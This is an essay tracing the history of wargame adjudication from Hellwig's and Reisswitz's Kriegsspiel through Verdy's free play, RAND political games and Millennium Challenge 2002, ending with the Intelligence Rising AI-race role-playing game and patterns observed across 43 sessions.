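# Kriegsspiel and the line of wargaming that leads to AI futures exercises

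## How the Prussian Kriegsspiel worked, 1812 to 1827

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions for opposing sides and those decisions change what happens next. *Kriegsspiel* is the German word for any such game, but English-speaking writers use it only for the family of umpired map games that the Prussian army used to train its officers from 1824. According to Henning (2021), in *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*, it was the first professional wargame introduced by any military organisation. Other armies adopted it after Prussia defeated France in 1870–71. Officers and, much later, policy analysts changed it substantially. Since 2017, researchers have run games with several of the same parts to explore how artificial intelligence might develop.

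Any wargame needs a way to decide what happens when a player acts, such as whether a charge succeeds. Wargamers call this adjudication, and over two centuries they have done it with fixed rules, dice, human judgement and mixtures of these. In the Kriegsspiel it is the job of the umpire, whom the Prussians called the *Vertraute*, or trusted person. The umpire is neutral, receives the players' orders, decides their results and controls what each side knows. The umpire knows where every unit stands and the players do not, so the game has hidden information, meaning facts that the umpire knows and some or all players lack. The games of this family differ most in who adjudicates and by what rule, and designers before 1824 mostly did without an umpire.

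### Games on squares

In 1780 Johann Christian Ludwig Hellwig, a mathematician in Brunswick who also taught young officers there, published a tactical game based on chess. His usual board had 1,617 squares (49 by 33), including mountains, swamps and water, and a player won by occupying the enemy's fortress. Combat stayed close to chess. Wintjes (2015), in *Europe’s Earliest Kriegsspiel?*, found from the original rulebooks that a piece captured an enemy piece within its range outright. Hellwig's revised edition of 1803 had separate rules for close and ranged combat, but a player could still predict every result.

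Johann Georg Julius Venturini, a Brunswick engineer lieutenant, published a rival to Hellwig's game in 1798, intended as an improvement on it. He added supply, made terrain affect combat, and allowed a unit to survive an attack "wounded", with most of its fighting power gone. In Hellwig's game a single attack destroyed a piece, and modern summaries often wrongly say the same of Venturini's.

Both men kept the squares, which caused most of what soldiers disliked about the games. Each square held only one piece, even when it represented a square mile of country. Rivers ran in straight lines and turned at right angles. In Venturini's game a single figure represented roughly an infantry brigade, so an officer could learn little from it about getting a battalion across a particular valley.

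Under such rules, the rulebook settled each encounter without anyone's judgment, and Hellwig's players could see the whole board once play had begun. Writers disagreed about whether chance should play a part. Venturini held that a good wargame should depend only on the will of its players, with no allowance for brave troops or lucky weather. An anonymous reviewer complained in 1803 that Venturini had left out a vital element of war. *Models of war 1770–1830* (Schuurman, 2017), which compares twelve games of the period, traces the dispute to its first practical result, a game by the Bohemian bank official Johann Ferdinand Opiz that his son published in 1806. Opiz used dice to determine battle losses, whether troops got into rough country, and whether unsupplied units deserted.

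### The father's cabinet of 1812

A father and son named Reisswitz then worked on the problem, and popular histories tend to conflate them. The father, Georg Leopold von Reisswitz, was a Prussian official who had time for wargames because he lost his post after Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806. He first modelled hills and valleys in damp sand on a table and used small wooden blocks for troops. The Prussian princes saw the game in 1811 and recommended it to their father, King Frederick William III.

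The elder Reisswitz thought wet sand unfit for a king, so in 1812 he delivered a cabinet whose drawers held the equipment and whose folding top made a playing surface about six feet square. Porcelain tiles with the terrain in painted relief covered the surface, and players could rearrange them to make new battlefields. The troops were porcelain blocks at a scale of 1:2,373. Players moved them freely over the ground, measuring with ruler and dividers, which was a large departure from chess. The royal family played often, but the apparatus cost far too much to reproduce, and he never finished the rules for hand-to-hand fighting or for the advantages of terrain. By 1816 he seems to have lost interest.

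Historians disagree about how much of the later game already existed in 1812. Schuurman's *A Game of Contexts* (2019) describes an 1812 version in which two teams sat in separate rooms and handed written directions to an umpire, who could forbid unrealistic moves, and everyone discussed the decisions afterwards. Wintjes's *Kriegsspieler of the Month*, a short biography of the inventor's son, credits the son with introducing the umpire. The son wrote that he had only improved his father's invention, which Wintjes attributes to reverence for his father. Schuurman's account of the umpire is better documented, because he cites the 1812 rulebook and Wintjes gives no reference for the point. Both agree that the son replaced the playing board with a real topographical map.

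### One turn under the 1824 rules

The son, Georg Heinrich Rudolf Johann von Reisswitz, was an artillery lieutenant in Berlin. He spent several years revising the game with fellow junior officers and published his rules in 1824. They covered single battles rather than whole campaigns, so he did not need the elaborate supply rules of Hellwig, Venturini and Opiz.

The umpire wrote the scenario before play. He gave each team its troops, starting positions and a task, such as driving the enemy from a position. The game had no fixed victory conditions. Reisswitz recommended four to six players a side, who divided the command among themselves as Prussian officers would. Only the umpire needed to know the rules.

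Each turn covered the same two minutes of battle for both sides. If a Red player wanted a cavalry squadron to ride around a small wood and threaten a Blue battery, he wrote an order, as he would in the field, and gave it to the umpire. He was not allowed to touch the piece himself.

Before delivering a player's written order, the umpire estimated how long a courier would need to carry it. If the ride from the player's command post took four minutes, he held the order back for two turns. He could decide that the courier never arrived, or that the enemy, Blue, caught him and read the order. Teammates also could not talk to each other and had to send written dispatches through the umpire (Heinemann, 2024, *Kriegsspiel dice*).

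When the order arrived, the umpire read it as the squadron's officer would have. An order to "go round the wood" didn't specify which side, so the umpire chose, and the player who wrote it had to accept his choice. The umpire had no table for this and used his judgement. Having their orders interpreted this way trained players to write short, clear ones.

Reisswitz used a table for movement. In one turn a squadron covered 400 paces over open ground, 250 through light forest and 100 uphill. He had the map and pieces made at a scale of 1:8,000, at which 400 paces took up one decimal inch, or about 3.8 centimetres. That makes his pace about 75 centimetres long, and the squadron's move over open ground about 300 metres. Each piece covered the same area, to scale, as the real formation would have covered in the field, so a player who tried to crowd three battalions into a narrow lane could see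 that they did not fit.

The umpire put pieces on the map only for troops in view and had to remember where the others were. He called the two teams to the table in turn and showed each the parts of the battlefield it could see from its command post or had heard about in reports. Separate maps in separate rooms became a standard arrangement under later rulebooks. Players could also have their own pieces on the map, as officers with an escort, and a player whose officer was killed was out of the game.

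Schuurman calls the umpire a "rule sink", which seems to me a fair name for what Reisswitz had done.

Earlier designers added rules to make their games more realistic, but each new rule made the game harder to play. Reisswitz could keep his rulebook short because he left the complexity to the umpire. He knew that extra rules would have prevented some silly moves, but thought they would distract from the main business of the game. An experienced officer acting as umpire could forbid such moves instead. The game therefore depended on finding such an officer, and Henning calls this reliance on umpires the crucial limitation of the Kriegsspiel.

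### What the dice decided

The umpire had less freedom once troops began fighting. Reisswitz designed five dice for combat. Users cut the faces from a printed sheet and glued them onto wooden cubes. Each face had many numbers and symbols, and the umpire read the one that matched the weapon, range and situation.

| Die | Close combat at odds of | Fire |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1:1 | Line infantry, and skirmishers in the open; also whether a howitzer sets a village alight |
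| II | 3:2 | Skirmishers firing from cover |
| III | 2:1 | Artillery with a good field of fire |
| IV | 3:1 | None |
| V | 4:1 | Artillery with a bad field of fire |

For a hand-to-hand fight, the umpire chose a die based on the ratio of the two sides' numbers, then adjusted the choice for terrain, the types of unit and the circumstances of the attack. Heinemann gives the example of a unit that outnumbers its enemy three to one, which calls for Die IV, but attacks in circumstances that lower the choice by three dice. The umpire therefore rolls Die I, which gives an even chance. The roll determined the casualties and whether the loser fell back, retreated in disorder or routed. For some time afterwards, a beaten unit could neither attack nor defend itself.

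Reisswitz took the idea of dice from Opiz and gave two reasons for using them. The first was that troops in the same position perform differently, because their emotions vary and they misjudge distances. The second was that if similar situations always produced similar results, players would calculate the best move and never need a reserve. Dice gave players a reason to prepare for bad outcomes as well as good ones, as a sensible commander does.

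Reisswitz claimed that the numbers on the dice came from real trials. He served on the commission that tested new artillery and had access to the results of its test firings, some of which General Gerhard von Scharnhorst had published in 1813. Yet the game's losses from fire were so high that a group of officers began reworking them in 1826 and published a correction in 1828. Wintjes leaves open whether the trials misled Reisswitz, he miscalculated, or he made some figures up. Officers could still learn from the game to write clear orders and keep a reserve, but its casualty rates would have given badly wrong predictions of the losses in a real attack.

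### A half-battalion under fire

Reisswitz measured damage in points. A half-battalion of 450 line infantry had 90 points, or one point for every five men. A squadron of 90 cavalry had 60 points, or one point for every 1.5 riders. Some popular summaries invert this ratio and give 1.5 points per rider. Riders counted for more than foot soldiers because they moved faster and in looser order, so the same fire hit fewer of them.

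The umpire tracked damage on a losses table, a sheet with columns of numbered dots for the different kinds of troops. Each unit had a pin, which the umpire moved down its column as the unit took damage.

Suppose a half-battalion in the middle of a Blue line loses 15 points to dice rolls over several turns. Its pin now stands at 15. It has lost 75 men, a sixth of its strength, and the umpire replaces its piece with a shorter one marked 5/6. Since the pieces are to scale, a gap opens in the line on the map. If Blue has kept infantry in reserve, he can order it forward to fill the gap, as long as the order arrives in time. If he has not, Red's cavalry may ride through and attack the neighbouring units in the flank. At 30 points, the umpire swaps in an even shorter piece, marked 4/6, and the gap widens. At 45 points, with 225 men lost, the umpire removes the half-battalion, although half its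 men are notionally alive. Reisswitz assumed that a body of infantry that had lost half its strength was of no more use, and that the survivors would usually run.

Other troops stayed on the map until their points ran out, so the squadron disappeared only at 60.

### Adoption, and the death of Reisswitz

Prince Wilhelm, a son of the king, joined Reisswitz's circle of players and in 1824 arranged a demonstration for senior generals, including Karl von Müffling, chief of the general staff. *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"*, by the Conflict Simulation Group at the University of Würzburg, gives Müffling's reaction as "This is not a game, it is a school for war!" The quotation comes from an article that Ernst Dannhauer, a friend of Reisswitz, published fifty years after the event, so the wording may not be exact. Some popular accounts name Helmuth von Moltke instead of Müffling, but Moltke became an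 influential supporter of the game later. Müffling had also directed Prussia's first topographical survey, and the Würzburg group suspects that the game appealed to him partly because it was played on the new maps.

Within weeks he obtained a royal order for every regiment to buy a set and play regularly in winter. Reisswitz opened a workshop with a tin foundry, painters and carpenters, and sold the game for 30 thalers a box. The first sets reached the regiments that summer.

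Regiments that owned a set did not always play with it. In the Twenty-Fourth Infantry Regiment, the commander put the king's gift in storage and valued it almost as highly as the regimental flag. When his officers did play, one session ended in a drunken brawl, and the regiment gave up the game. Schuurman takes the story from a regimental history of 1857 and judges the game's progress in its first decades "decidedly uneven". The order of 1824 is good evidence of what the king and Müffling wanted, but much weaker evidence of how much Prussian officers played.

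Reisswitz was briefly a celebrity. Grand Duke Nicholas invited him to St Petersburg to show the game, and he mixed in high society there. In 1826 the army promoted him to captain and moved him from Berlin to an artillery brigade in provincial Torgau, which he apparently took as a banishment. According to one rumour, he was moved because young officers in his charge had misbehaved. Dannhauer blamed envious people at court, who had reported harmless remarks as insults. On 1 September 1827, during a visit to his father, Reisswitz shot himself. He left no known papers, and nearly every account of his last years goes back to Dannhauer's article.

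## From fixed rules to the umpire's judgement, and from armies to policy games

After Reisswitz's death a few clubs of officers kept his game going and added detail to it. Wilhelm von Tschischwitz, an infantry officer, shortened the rules in 1862. His rulebook had 21 pages, compared with 71 in Reisswitz's and 53 in the club edition of 1855. He replaced the special dice with ordinary ones and added railways, the telegraph and breech-loading guns. But by 1874 his fourth edition had grown to 34 pages, and in 1877 a Saxon captain named Naumann published a set of rules that ran to 112.

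### Meckel's complaints and Verdy's answer

In the years after the war of 1870–71, Jakob Meckel, a first lieutenant who had fought in it, made four complaints about Kriegsspiel. The rules restricted the umpire so much that an experienced officer could not use the game to pass on what he knew. They were too mechanical to fit each fight's particular character. Working out losses from tables was slow and added little realism. And few officers bothered to learn the rules, so bored or incapable men ran many of the games. The shortage of willing umpires was the most serious problem in practice, because the wars had made far more officers want to play.

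Schuurman gives Meckel's own example of an error in the tables. Three Red platoons cross open ground to attack two Blue platoons in a good defensive position, and lose a third of their men on the way. Red now has as many men as Blue, so rules based only on numbers give it a good chance of winning. Meckel thought this absurd, since Red's morale would have collapsed well before it lost a third of its men. Young officers who learned from such results would form false ideas about war.

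Meckel's remedy, in a rulebook of 1875, kept the dice but split an attack into stages. At each stage, before anyone rolled, the umpire considered the troops' condition and nerve and chose one of five columns in a table, from "smallest effect" to "greatest effect". When an infantry platoon fired for two and a half minutes at cavalry 400 to 500 metres away, the smallest column gave 5 hits on a roll of 1 and 20 on a roll of 6. The greatest gave 60 hits on a 1 and 120 on a 6. The best roll in the smallest column gave a third as many hits as the worst roll in the greatest, so the umpire's choice of column could matter much more than the throw. The game was also slower than those Meckel had complained about, because the umpire repeated this procedure several times in one attack.

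In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois, who had headed the general staff's intelligence section during the war with France, went further and dropped the rules, the dice and the table of losses because beginners could not use them. He had noticed that when somebody proposed a game, the usual answer was that nobody present knew how to run one. His model was the staff ride, in which officers travelled over real country and gave orders to imaginary troops while a senior officer decided the results. Verdy moved this method indoors to a map. He retained the separate rooms for the two teams, the written orders and the hidden information. Ordinary matches could serve as troops. The umpire measured distances with a ruler, decided every fight as he saw fit, and gave his reasons in the discussion afterwards.

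His book, which contains no manual, follows one invented game near Leipzig from beginning to end. It gives each order and each of the umpire's decisions, with comments on what a commander should have done.

In the older form of Kriegsspiel, tables and dice determine most results, while in Verdy's form the umpire decides them by judgement. Writers came to call these rigid and free Kriegsspiel.

### What each form gains and loses

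William Livermore, an engineer officer in the US Army, translated German wargame rules and then compared their casualty tables with statistics from the American Civil War and from Prussia's wars of 1866 and 1870–71. According to Caffrey (2000), in *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming*, the German tables usually gave losses that were too low, and Livermore corrected them. Nobody could have done the same for an umpire who decided by experience, because he left no table to correct. But correcting a table did not help when a player did something the author of the rules had not foreseen.

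An umpire who judges freely can rule on any order in a minute, and can take account of surprise, exhaustion or a stupid plan. But his rulings reflect his own idea of war. If he believes that a determined bayonet charge usually succeeds, it will usually succeed in his games, and the players may mistake the result for experience. Verdy's contemporaries saw that his method needed very good umpires. Some thought it suited the general staff, but that ordinary regiments would do better with rules.

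Caffrey describes two ways free play went wrong in Germany. The veterans of 1871 retired and died, and the umpires who replaced them had never seen war. Rank also interfered, since a player who outranked the umpire tended to prefer his own opinion. The worst case was Kaiser Wilhelm II, who attended the staff rides, announced his plan before anyone else had spoken, and always won. As chief of staff, Moltke had guarded against this by asking the most junior officer for a plan first. A table of losses would also have given some protection, because a player's rank doesn't affect the roll of a die.

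### Did free play replace the rigid form?

Henning collected 18 Prussian rulebooks published between 1824 and 1903 to test the claim, made in most accounts, that free play drove out the rigid game from the mid-1870s. Of these, 16 use dice, and the two exceptions both date from 1903. Friedrich Immanuel thought dice unnecessary but let the umpire choose, and Fritz von Eynatten's revision of Meckel's rules left them out. Meckel himself had insisted on dice several times, but he referred readers to earlier rulebooks for much of the detail. Henning suggests that people who only skimmed his work may have concluded that he had abolished dice.

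That is good evidence about what officers published but weaker evidence about how they played, because a free game hardly needs a rulebook. Verdy's book is not among the 18. Schuurman, relying partly on an American survey of 1959, says that most later German games were of Verdy's type, but neither he nor Henning has a count of games played. Free play was also older than the usual account suggests. Verdy said that his own club had played in a similar way nearly twenty years earlier, Meckel observed that players had long been "emancipating themselves from the rules", and an anonymous author in Zürich had published a free wargame in 1840. Most likely, rigid rules stayed in print throughout while many umpires used as much of them as they liked.

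### Copies abroad, and the victories of 1866 and 1870

Other armies had shown little interest before 1870. A French translation of Reisswitz's rules reached the French army in 1829 and a Dutch one appeared in 1836, but neither had much effect. Caffrey finds that much the same thing happened in one country after another once Prussia had beaten France. A young officer translated a German manual, improved some part of it, met resistance from his superiors, and eventually saw the army adopt it. Britain had official rules by 1872, based on Tschischwitz. Verdy's book came out in Brussels in 1877 as *Essai de simplification du jeu de guerre*, with a subtitle that described operations without tables or dice. Meckel went to Japan in 1885 as an adviser to its general staff.

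In the United States, General William Sherman rejected Livermore's game because it treated men as blocks of wood, when soldiers feel fear and need leaders. The navy was more receptive, and the Naval War College has held wargames every year since 1889. Farrand Sayre, an American officer who preferred the free form, wrote that "we have less patience than the Germans," who had found the rigid form too great a strain on theirs.

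The armies that copied the game assumed that it had helped Prussia win. Caffrey (2019), in *On Wargaming*, still thinks it probably did. He argues that Prussia's forces were outnumbered more often than not, its advantages in weapons were mixed and its training was similar to its enemies', so something else must explain such lopsided victories.

The argument holds only if it rules out other explanations, and for 1870 it has not. According to Wawro's *The Franco-Prussian War* (2003), Prussia and its German allies had twice as many troops as France. An essay also titled *The Franco-Prussian War* (2009), which draws on the historian Michael Howard, cites Prussia's better artillery and the railways, which Prussia kept in order while the French system quickly broke down. In 1866, Prussian infantry had breech-loading rifles, while the Austrians still used muzzle-loaders.

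The dates are also a problem for Caffrey's argument. Schuurman finds that wargames gained a firm foothold in the Prussian army only around 1860, and a 1908 bibliography lists 11 German publications on them in the 1860s and 31 in the 1870s. Much of the enthusiasm therefore came after the victories. The officers who played most were often the ones who also went on staff rides, studied military history and attended the war college, so nobody can separate the effect of the games from that of the other training. Caffrey concedes this difficulty when he writes about staff and war colleges. The games may well have helped, but without a controlled comparison, such as two similar armies of which only one played, we cannot tell from the wars how much.

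Caffrey is also careless with some details. He dates Moltke's appointment as chief of staff to 1837, twenty years too early. In *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars*, Halstead complains that historians of wargaming often overstate what particular games achieved, and cites Caffrey's account of a British game of 1905 as an example.

The most influential decision in that game came before play began. Major General James Grierson set it up to study how Britain might send an army to Belgium if Germany invaded. His scenario had the Germans entering Belgium several months into a war with France, and with only about seven corps. Umpires then resolved nine turns of orders, none of which tested either assumption. Yet the historian John Gooch, whom Halstead cites, found that the game left British planners believing they would have plenty of time, and that this belief took years to dispel. Grierson had written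 the invasion of Belgium into the scenario, so the game did not foresee Germany's war plan, although the British defence ministry's modern wargaming handbook credits it with doing so.

### Players who act for governments

Grierson's players commanded armies, but in the 1950s researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked mainly for the US Air Force, built games in which players acted for whole governments. RAND's mathematicians and economists had first tried a Cold War game that assigned numerical values to political and economic strength. The social scientists abandoned it because a game simple enough to calculate was too simple to be much use for studying foreign policy. Meckel's second complaint was much the same, though this does not prove that anyone at RAND took the idea from him.

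In *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959), the sociologists Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier describe what replaced it. They ran four games in 1955 and 1956, the last with diplomats from the State Department. Each player or team represented a country and submitted its moves in writing, such as a note to an ally, an offer of aid or a troop movement. Referees ruled on whether a government could do what its player proposed, and introduced events outside any player's control, such as the death of a leader.

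The referees had less to decide than Verdy's umpire. If the American team offered France a treaty, the French player decided whether to accept it. A referee had to decide how people reacted only when no player represented them, as with public opinion or a small neutral country. The players now had to make the difficult judgements. The French player, for example, had to know enough about France to refuse a treaty when France would have refused it.

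Goldhamer and Speier thought the games useful for teaching, for trying out a strategy before it was tried in the real world, and for finding questions that needed research. In *Political Gaming*, a talk to the US Army War College, Bloomfield (1959) compared the new political exercise with the traditional war game and admitted that people still raised their eyebrows at grown men playing it. The old quarrel between free and rigid games soon reappeared. In *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, another RAND paper, Shubik and Brewer (1971) reported the view that free games are unscientific, because nobody can repeat one and get comparable results, while rigid games exclude any interesting possibility the designer has not included. Their compromise was a game for one person at a computer, with rules they called "quasi-rigid".

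### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over adjudication arose in a game that used computers, even though they can apply thousands of rules in seconds. The game was Millennium Challenge 2002, run that summer by the US Joint Forces Command, which tried out new ways of fighting. It involved about 13,500 people, cost some $250 million, and combined live troops with simulated forces. Blue was the United States, and Red was a country on the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red.

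Van Riper expected Blue to strike first, so he struck before it could. He sent his orders by motorcycle courier, so Blue had no radio messages to intercept, and attacked the fleet with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats. In the simulation, the attack sank an aircraft carrier and more than a dozen other ships. The directors then refloated the fleet and continued the exercise. They restricted Red more and more, telling it to expose air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them and forbidding it to fire on aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. When Van Riper found that others were overruling his orders, he gave up command of Red and stayed on as an adviser.

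Besides objecting to the refloated ships, he said the command had promised free play and then scripted a Blue victory that it could present as proof of new, untested concepts.

The organisers answered that a game of this size had many purposes. General William Kernan, who headed the command, had live troops waiting to practise a landing and could not send them home in the first week just because a simulated fleet had sunk. His deputy, Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, denied that anyone had fixed the result. He said Red had been free in some parts and restricted in others so that particular experiments could take place.

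The reply justifies starting again, but not treating Blue's eventual victory as evidence. The command's own report later supported much of Van Riper's case on that point. Micah Zenko's account of the exercise, *Millennium Challenge* (2015), quotes the report as saying that the directors had constrained Red until the end state was scripted. Van Riper's first strike is also limited evidence, since it was one run of one simulation and a real fleet might have shot down more of the missiles. The argument was partly about the computer's rules for missiles and ships, but mainly about who could set a result aside, which no rule in the simulation covered.

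### Can role-play forecast what people will do?

None of these games came with a measure of how often such games are right. Kesten Green, a New Zealand researcher, and J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to measure this for a simpler kind of game that has no umpire.

In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002), Green disguised six real conflicts, including a pay dispute between nurses and their employers, so that participants would not recognise them. Some people read a description and picked the most likely decision from a short list. Others each played someone in the conflict and argued with the other side, and the group's final decision counted as its forecast. The role-plays used 933 people, mostly students, and produced 158 forecasts.

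Two later studies by Green and Armstrong added conflicts and comparisons. *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2007) compared how well experts and novices forecast decisions using unaided judgement. In *Role Thinking* (2011), participants worked alone, thinking through the conflict from each party's point of view.

| Method | Study | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
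| Unaided judgement, mostly students | 2002 | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 2002 | 99 | 37% |
| Role-play between people | 2002 | 158 | 64% |
| Unaided judgement, novices | 2007 | 169 | 29% |
| Unaided judgement, experts | 2007 | 106 | 32% |
| Imagining the roles, novices | 2011 | 107 | 33% |
| Imagining the roles, experts | 2011 | 101 | 31% |

Guessing at random from the lists would have been right about 28% of the time. The experts barely beat that, and people who imagined the roles did no better than the experts. In the 2011 comparison, groups that actually met were right 60% of the time. The difference suggests that the gain comes from having to deal with other people, who refuse, bluff and lose their tempers in ways that one person thinking alone does not foresee.

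The 158 role-plays were repeated runs of the same six conflicts, and the 2011 study covered only nine, so the samples are smaller than they look. The researchers knew how each conflict had ended when they chose it and prepared the materials, so their descriptions could have unintentionally hinted at the right answer. Still, the people using their own judgement read about the same conflicts and any such hint helped them little, and a gap of 64% to 28% is large.

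Designers of AI games have since cited these experiments, but the task was much narrower than exploring an open future. Each conflict had already ended, and participants either chose from a handful of outcomes or made a decision that the researchers matched to one of them. The true outcome was always on the list, so the researchers could calculate a hit rate. Someone asking how the next ten years will go has no such list, and the most important event may be one that no participant has thought of.

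A long game also involves many successive decisions. If role-play gets each of five decisions right 60% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get the whole sequence right about 8% of the time. Green's groups only had to predict what people would decide. A game may also have to determine whether a new weapon works, or whether an invention arrives in two years or in ten. Players cannot settle these questions by arguing, so someone else has to settle them.

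## Intelligence Rising, 2017 to the present

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. Players act for governments and technology companies, and an umpire, usually called the facilitator in AI exercises, decides whether their plans work and narrates what follows. In the earliest sessions the facilitator relied almost entirely on judgement. The designers later added dice, scores and a chart of inventions, but still left a good deal to the facilitator's judgement.

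### From free role-play to a technology tree

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) dates the first session to July 2017. Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, was visiting the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where he and two researchers acted out a possible future of AI. According to CSER's page about the game, *Intelligence Rising*, it "did not end well". Over the next two years Avin developed the exercise with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher.

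*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes about 30 early sessions of 3 to 70 people. Players chose their own roles, from presidents to advocacy groups, and could try anything they thought of. A game had four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. The facilitator decided the results, sometimes using a random number. To keep play realistic without making it dull, the designers suggested that one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. One game, with players as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU, ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1% and China about to found a small city on Mars. Someone had also built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), and estimates of the chance that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

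These games differed so much that the designers found it hard to see patterns in them. They therefore fixed the roles and added a technology tree, a chart of inventions in which players must reach earlier ones before researching later ones. In September 2019 a larger group met in Oxford for five days and turned this into a full tabletop game. Because of the pandemic, they began testing an online version in April 2020. It had a simpler tree, conditions for winning and losing, and "concerns", which are harmful side effects of new AI products that players can try to reduce. In-person games resumed in 2022.

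CSER explains that the added structure made sessions more consistent and reduced the expertise a facilitator needed. Verdy had removed rules to make Kriegsspiel easier to run, but his beginners were officers who already knew something about war. Few people know enough about AI research, business and diplomacy to improvise all three. CSER still lists free-form versions for large groups and for senior decision-makers.

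### Which ancestors the designers name

Avin and colleagues trace serious role-play to Prussian wargames, which they date to the late eighteenth century, well before the army adopted Kriegsspiel in 1824. They also cite Spenser Wilkinson, who promoted wargames in the British army in the 1880s. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend Peter Perla's *The Art of Wargaming* (1990) to newcomers and cite work from the 1960s on nuclear war. They say they read more closely about traditional wargames than about business wargames when designing the game.

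The designers say that their game descends from military wargaming, but not that they took any particular rule from Reisswitz or Verdy. Secret orders and a neutral umpire had long been common in games, so the designers could have found them almost anywhere. The most similar older game is probably RAND's political game of the 1950s, whose players also acted for governments. Neither paper cites Goldhamer and Speier's account of it, so there is no documented link between the two games.

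### One turn of the online game

The players' slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, set out the basic rules. The four teams are the United States, China, and the technology companies Alphabet and Tencent. Some sessions used Microsoft or Baidu instead. Each team has scores for hard power (its armed forces), soft power (its influence), cyber power and budget. It also has AI "talent", which covers data and computing power as well as researchers. A game lasts four to six rounds, each taking about half an hour and representing two years.

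A round starts with negotiation. Each team then chooses two policy actions, such as a new law, a treaty or a naval blockade, and must make at least one of them public. A government that uses both to try to win an election has none left for AI safety. Each team also assigns all its talent, openly or in secret, to research or to new products. The teams make these choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves them all at once.

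In a hypothetical round, Alphabet publicly promises to share its safety research but secretly puts all its talent into a more powerful model. China publicly proposes a treaty and secretly tries to steal Alphabet's work. Alphabet cannot respond to the theft by strengthening its defences, because it has already used its actions. The facilitator decides how hard the theft is, rolls the dice, and privately tells the players involved what happened. Everyone else hears only about the promise and the proposed treaty.

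The facilitator rolls several six-sided dice, and a 5 or a 6 counts as a success. In the 2019 rules, a team rolled one die for each unit of talent on a research project. If a single success is enough, which is my assumption, a project succeeds 33% of the time with one die, 56% with two and 80% with four. At the first level of the tree, a general language model gives its owner another unit of talent, so a team that gets ahead in research can do more of it in the next round. The model also unlocks an automated propaganda tool that adds to soft power.

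The online tree has two branches, one for language and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and last level, players can build what the designers call radically transformative AI (RTAI), meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. RTAI can be either AGI, which in this game means a single system that pursues goals, or "comprehensive AI services", a collection of more specialised systems that together can do as much.

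A team wins if it develops RTAI safely, or if one of its powers stays at least three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if someone develops RTAI without enough safety work, or if the global stability score falls to zero.

Research in this game is close to rigid Kriegsspiel, because the tree and the dice determine most of the results. Policy is closer to free Kriegsspiel, because the facilitator decides whether an action is possible and which obstacles it meets, and only then uses dice. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that facilitators differed over how to handle the nationalisation of a company and even how to decide whether an advanced AI system was safe.

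### Why several winners are more dangerous than one

Several teams often reach RTAI on the last turn. Each then rolls separately for the safety of its system, and if any system proves unsafe, the story ends badly for everyone.

The danger grows quickly with each additional system. Suppose, for illustration, that each system has a 70% chance of being safe and the rolls are independent. With two systems, the chance that both are safe is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, and with three it falls to 34%. To restore a 70% chance that all three are safe, each would need to have about an 89% chance. A careful team also cannot make up for a careless one. If one system has a 95% chance of being safe and its rival has a 50% chance, the chance that both are safe is 47.5%.

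The calculation assumes that each system's risk is independent and that one unsafe system ruins everything. But real systems built with similar methods might share the same flaws. In the extreme case, they would all be safe or all be unsafe, and the second and third would add no danger. A safe system might also help people contain an unsafe one. If both assumptions roughly hold, though, a race is dangerous even when every team is as careful as a single developer would be.

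### What happened in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues looked for patterns in 43 games, lasting almost 200 hours in all, that Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher facilitated between September 2020 and July 2024. The analysis was led by Alexander Saeri, the paper's fourth author, who had not facilitated any of the games. He gave the three facilitators notes from their own games, and they separately answered three questions in writing: what policymakers needed to know, what kept happening in the games, and how their own views had changed. The three then met, put their answers on virtual sticky notes and sorted them into groups, ending up with 12 groups of recurring events.

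This procedure let each facilitator answer before hearing the others, but they had been exchanging lessons for years, and much of the evidence came from memory. Facilitators had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The form included a ranking of how strongly eleven themes had featured, but the paper gives no totals. It mostly uses words such as "often" and "in quite a few games", so a reader cannot tell whether runners-up attacked in eight games or in twenty.

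When all research was public, the technology companies almost always began to race. The rules encourage this, since a company wins by developing safe RTAI and early discoveries help it make later ones. The companies also spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners on safety near the end of the game.

**Slow governments.** In most games, companies advanced faster than governments could respond. Global stability started at 7 out of 10 and typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The designers say they built the game so that companies would run ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, so this result is not evidence that real companies will outrun real governments. The inaction came from the players, who could have regulated early but usually did not. Some were still working on misinformation when companies were close to RTAI. Even this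 inaction is hard to apply to real governments, which can take far more than the two actions the game allows every two years.

Theft of models or research secrets was one of the most common events. It mattered most late in the game, when one side often led in research and the other in cyber power. A successful theft could erase a lead built over several rounds, and it often surprised teams that had ignored security. The facilitators drew a practical lesson about protecting AI models, which seems reasonable, but the game's rules determined how often theft worked.

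**Attacks by the runner-up.** In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the side that was ahead to stop it from deploying RTAI. The attacker could use a cyber operation or military force, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. The motive is plausible, since a government might see a rival's RTAI as a threat to its existence. However, a player about to lose a game can order a missile strike without the risk of war that a real leader would face.

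When players agreed to slow down or to build radically transformative AI together, at least one party usually cheated, though few games produced such agreements. The facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply or try to defect, and made defection harder if the players had put effort into verification. This is a sensible way to test a treaty, but it also suggests cheating to every player at the same time.

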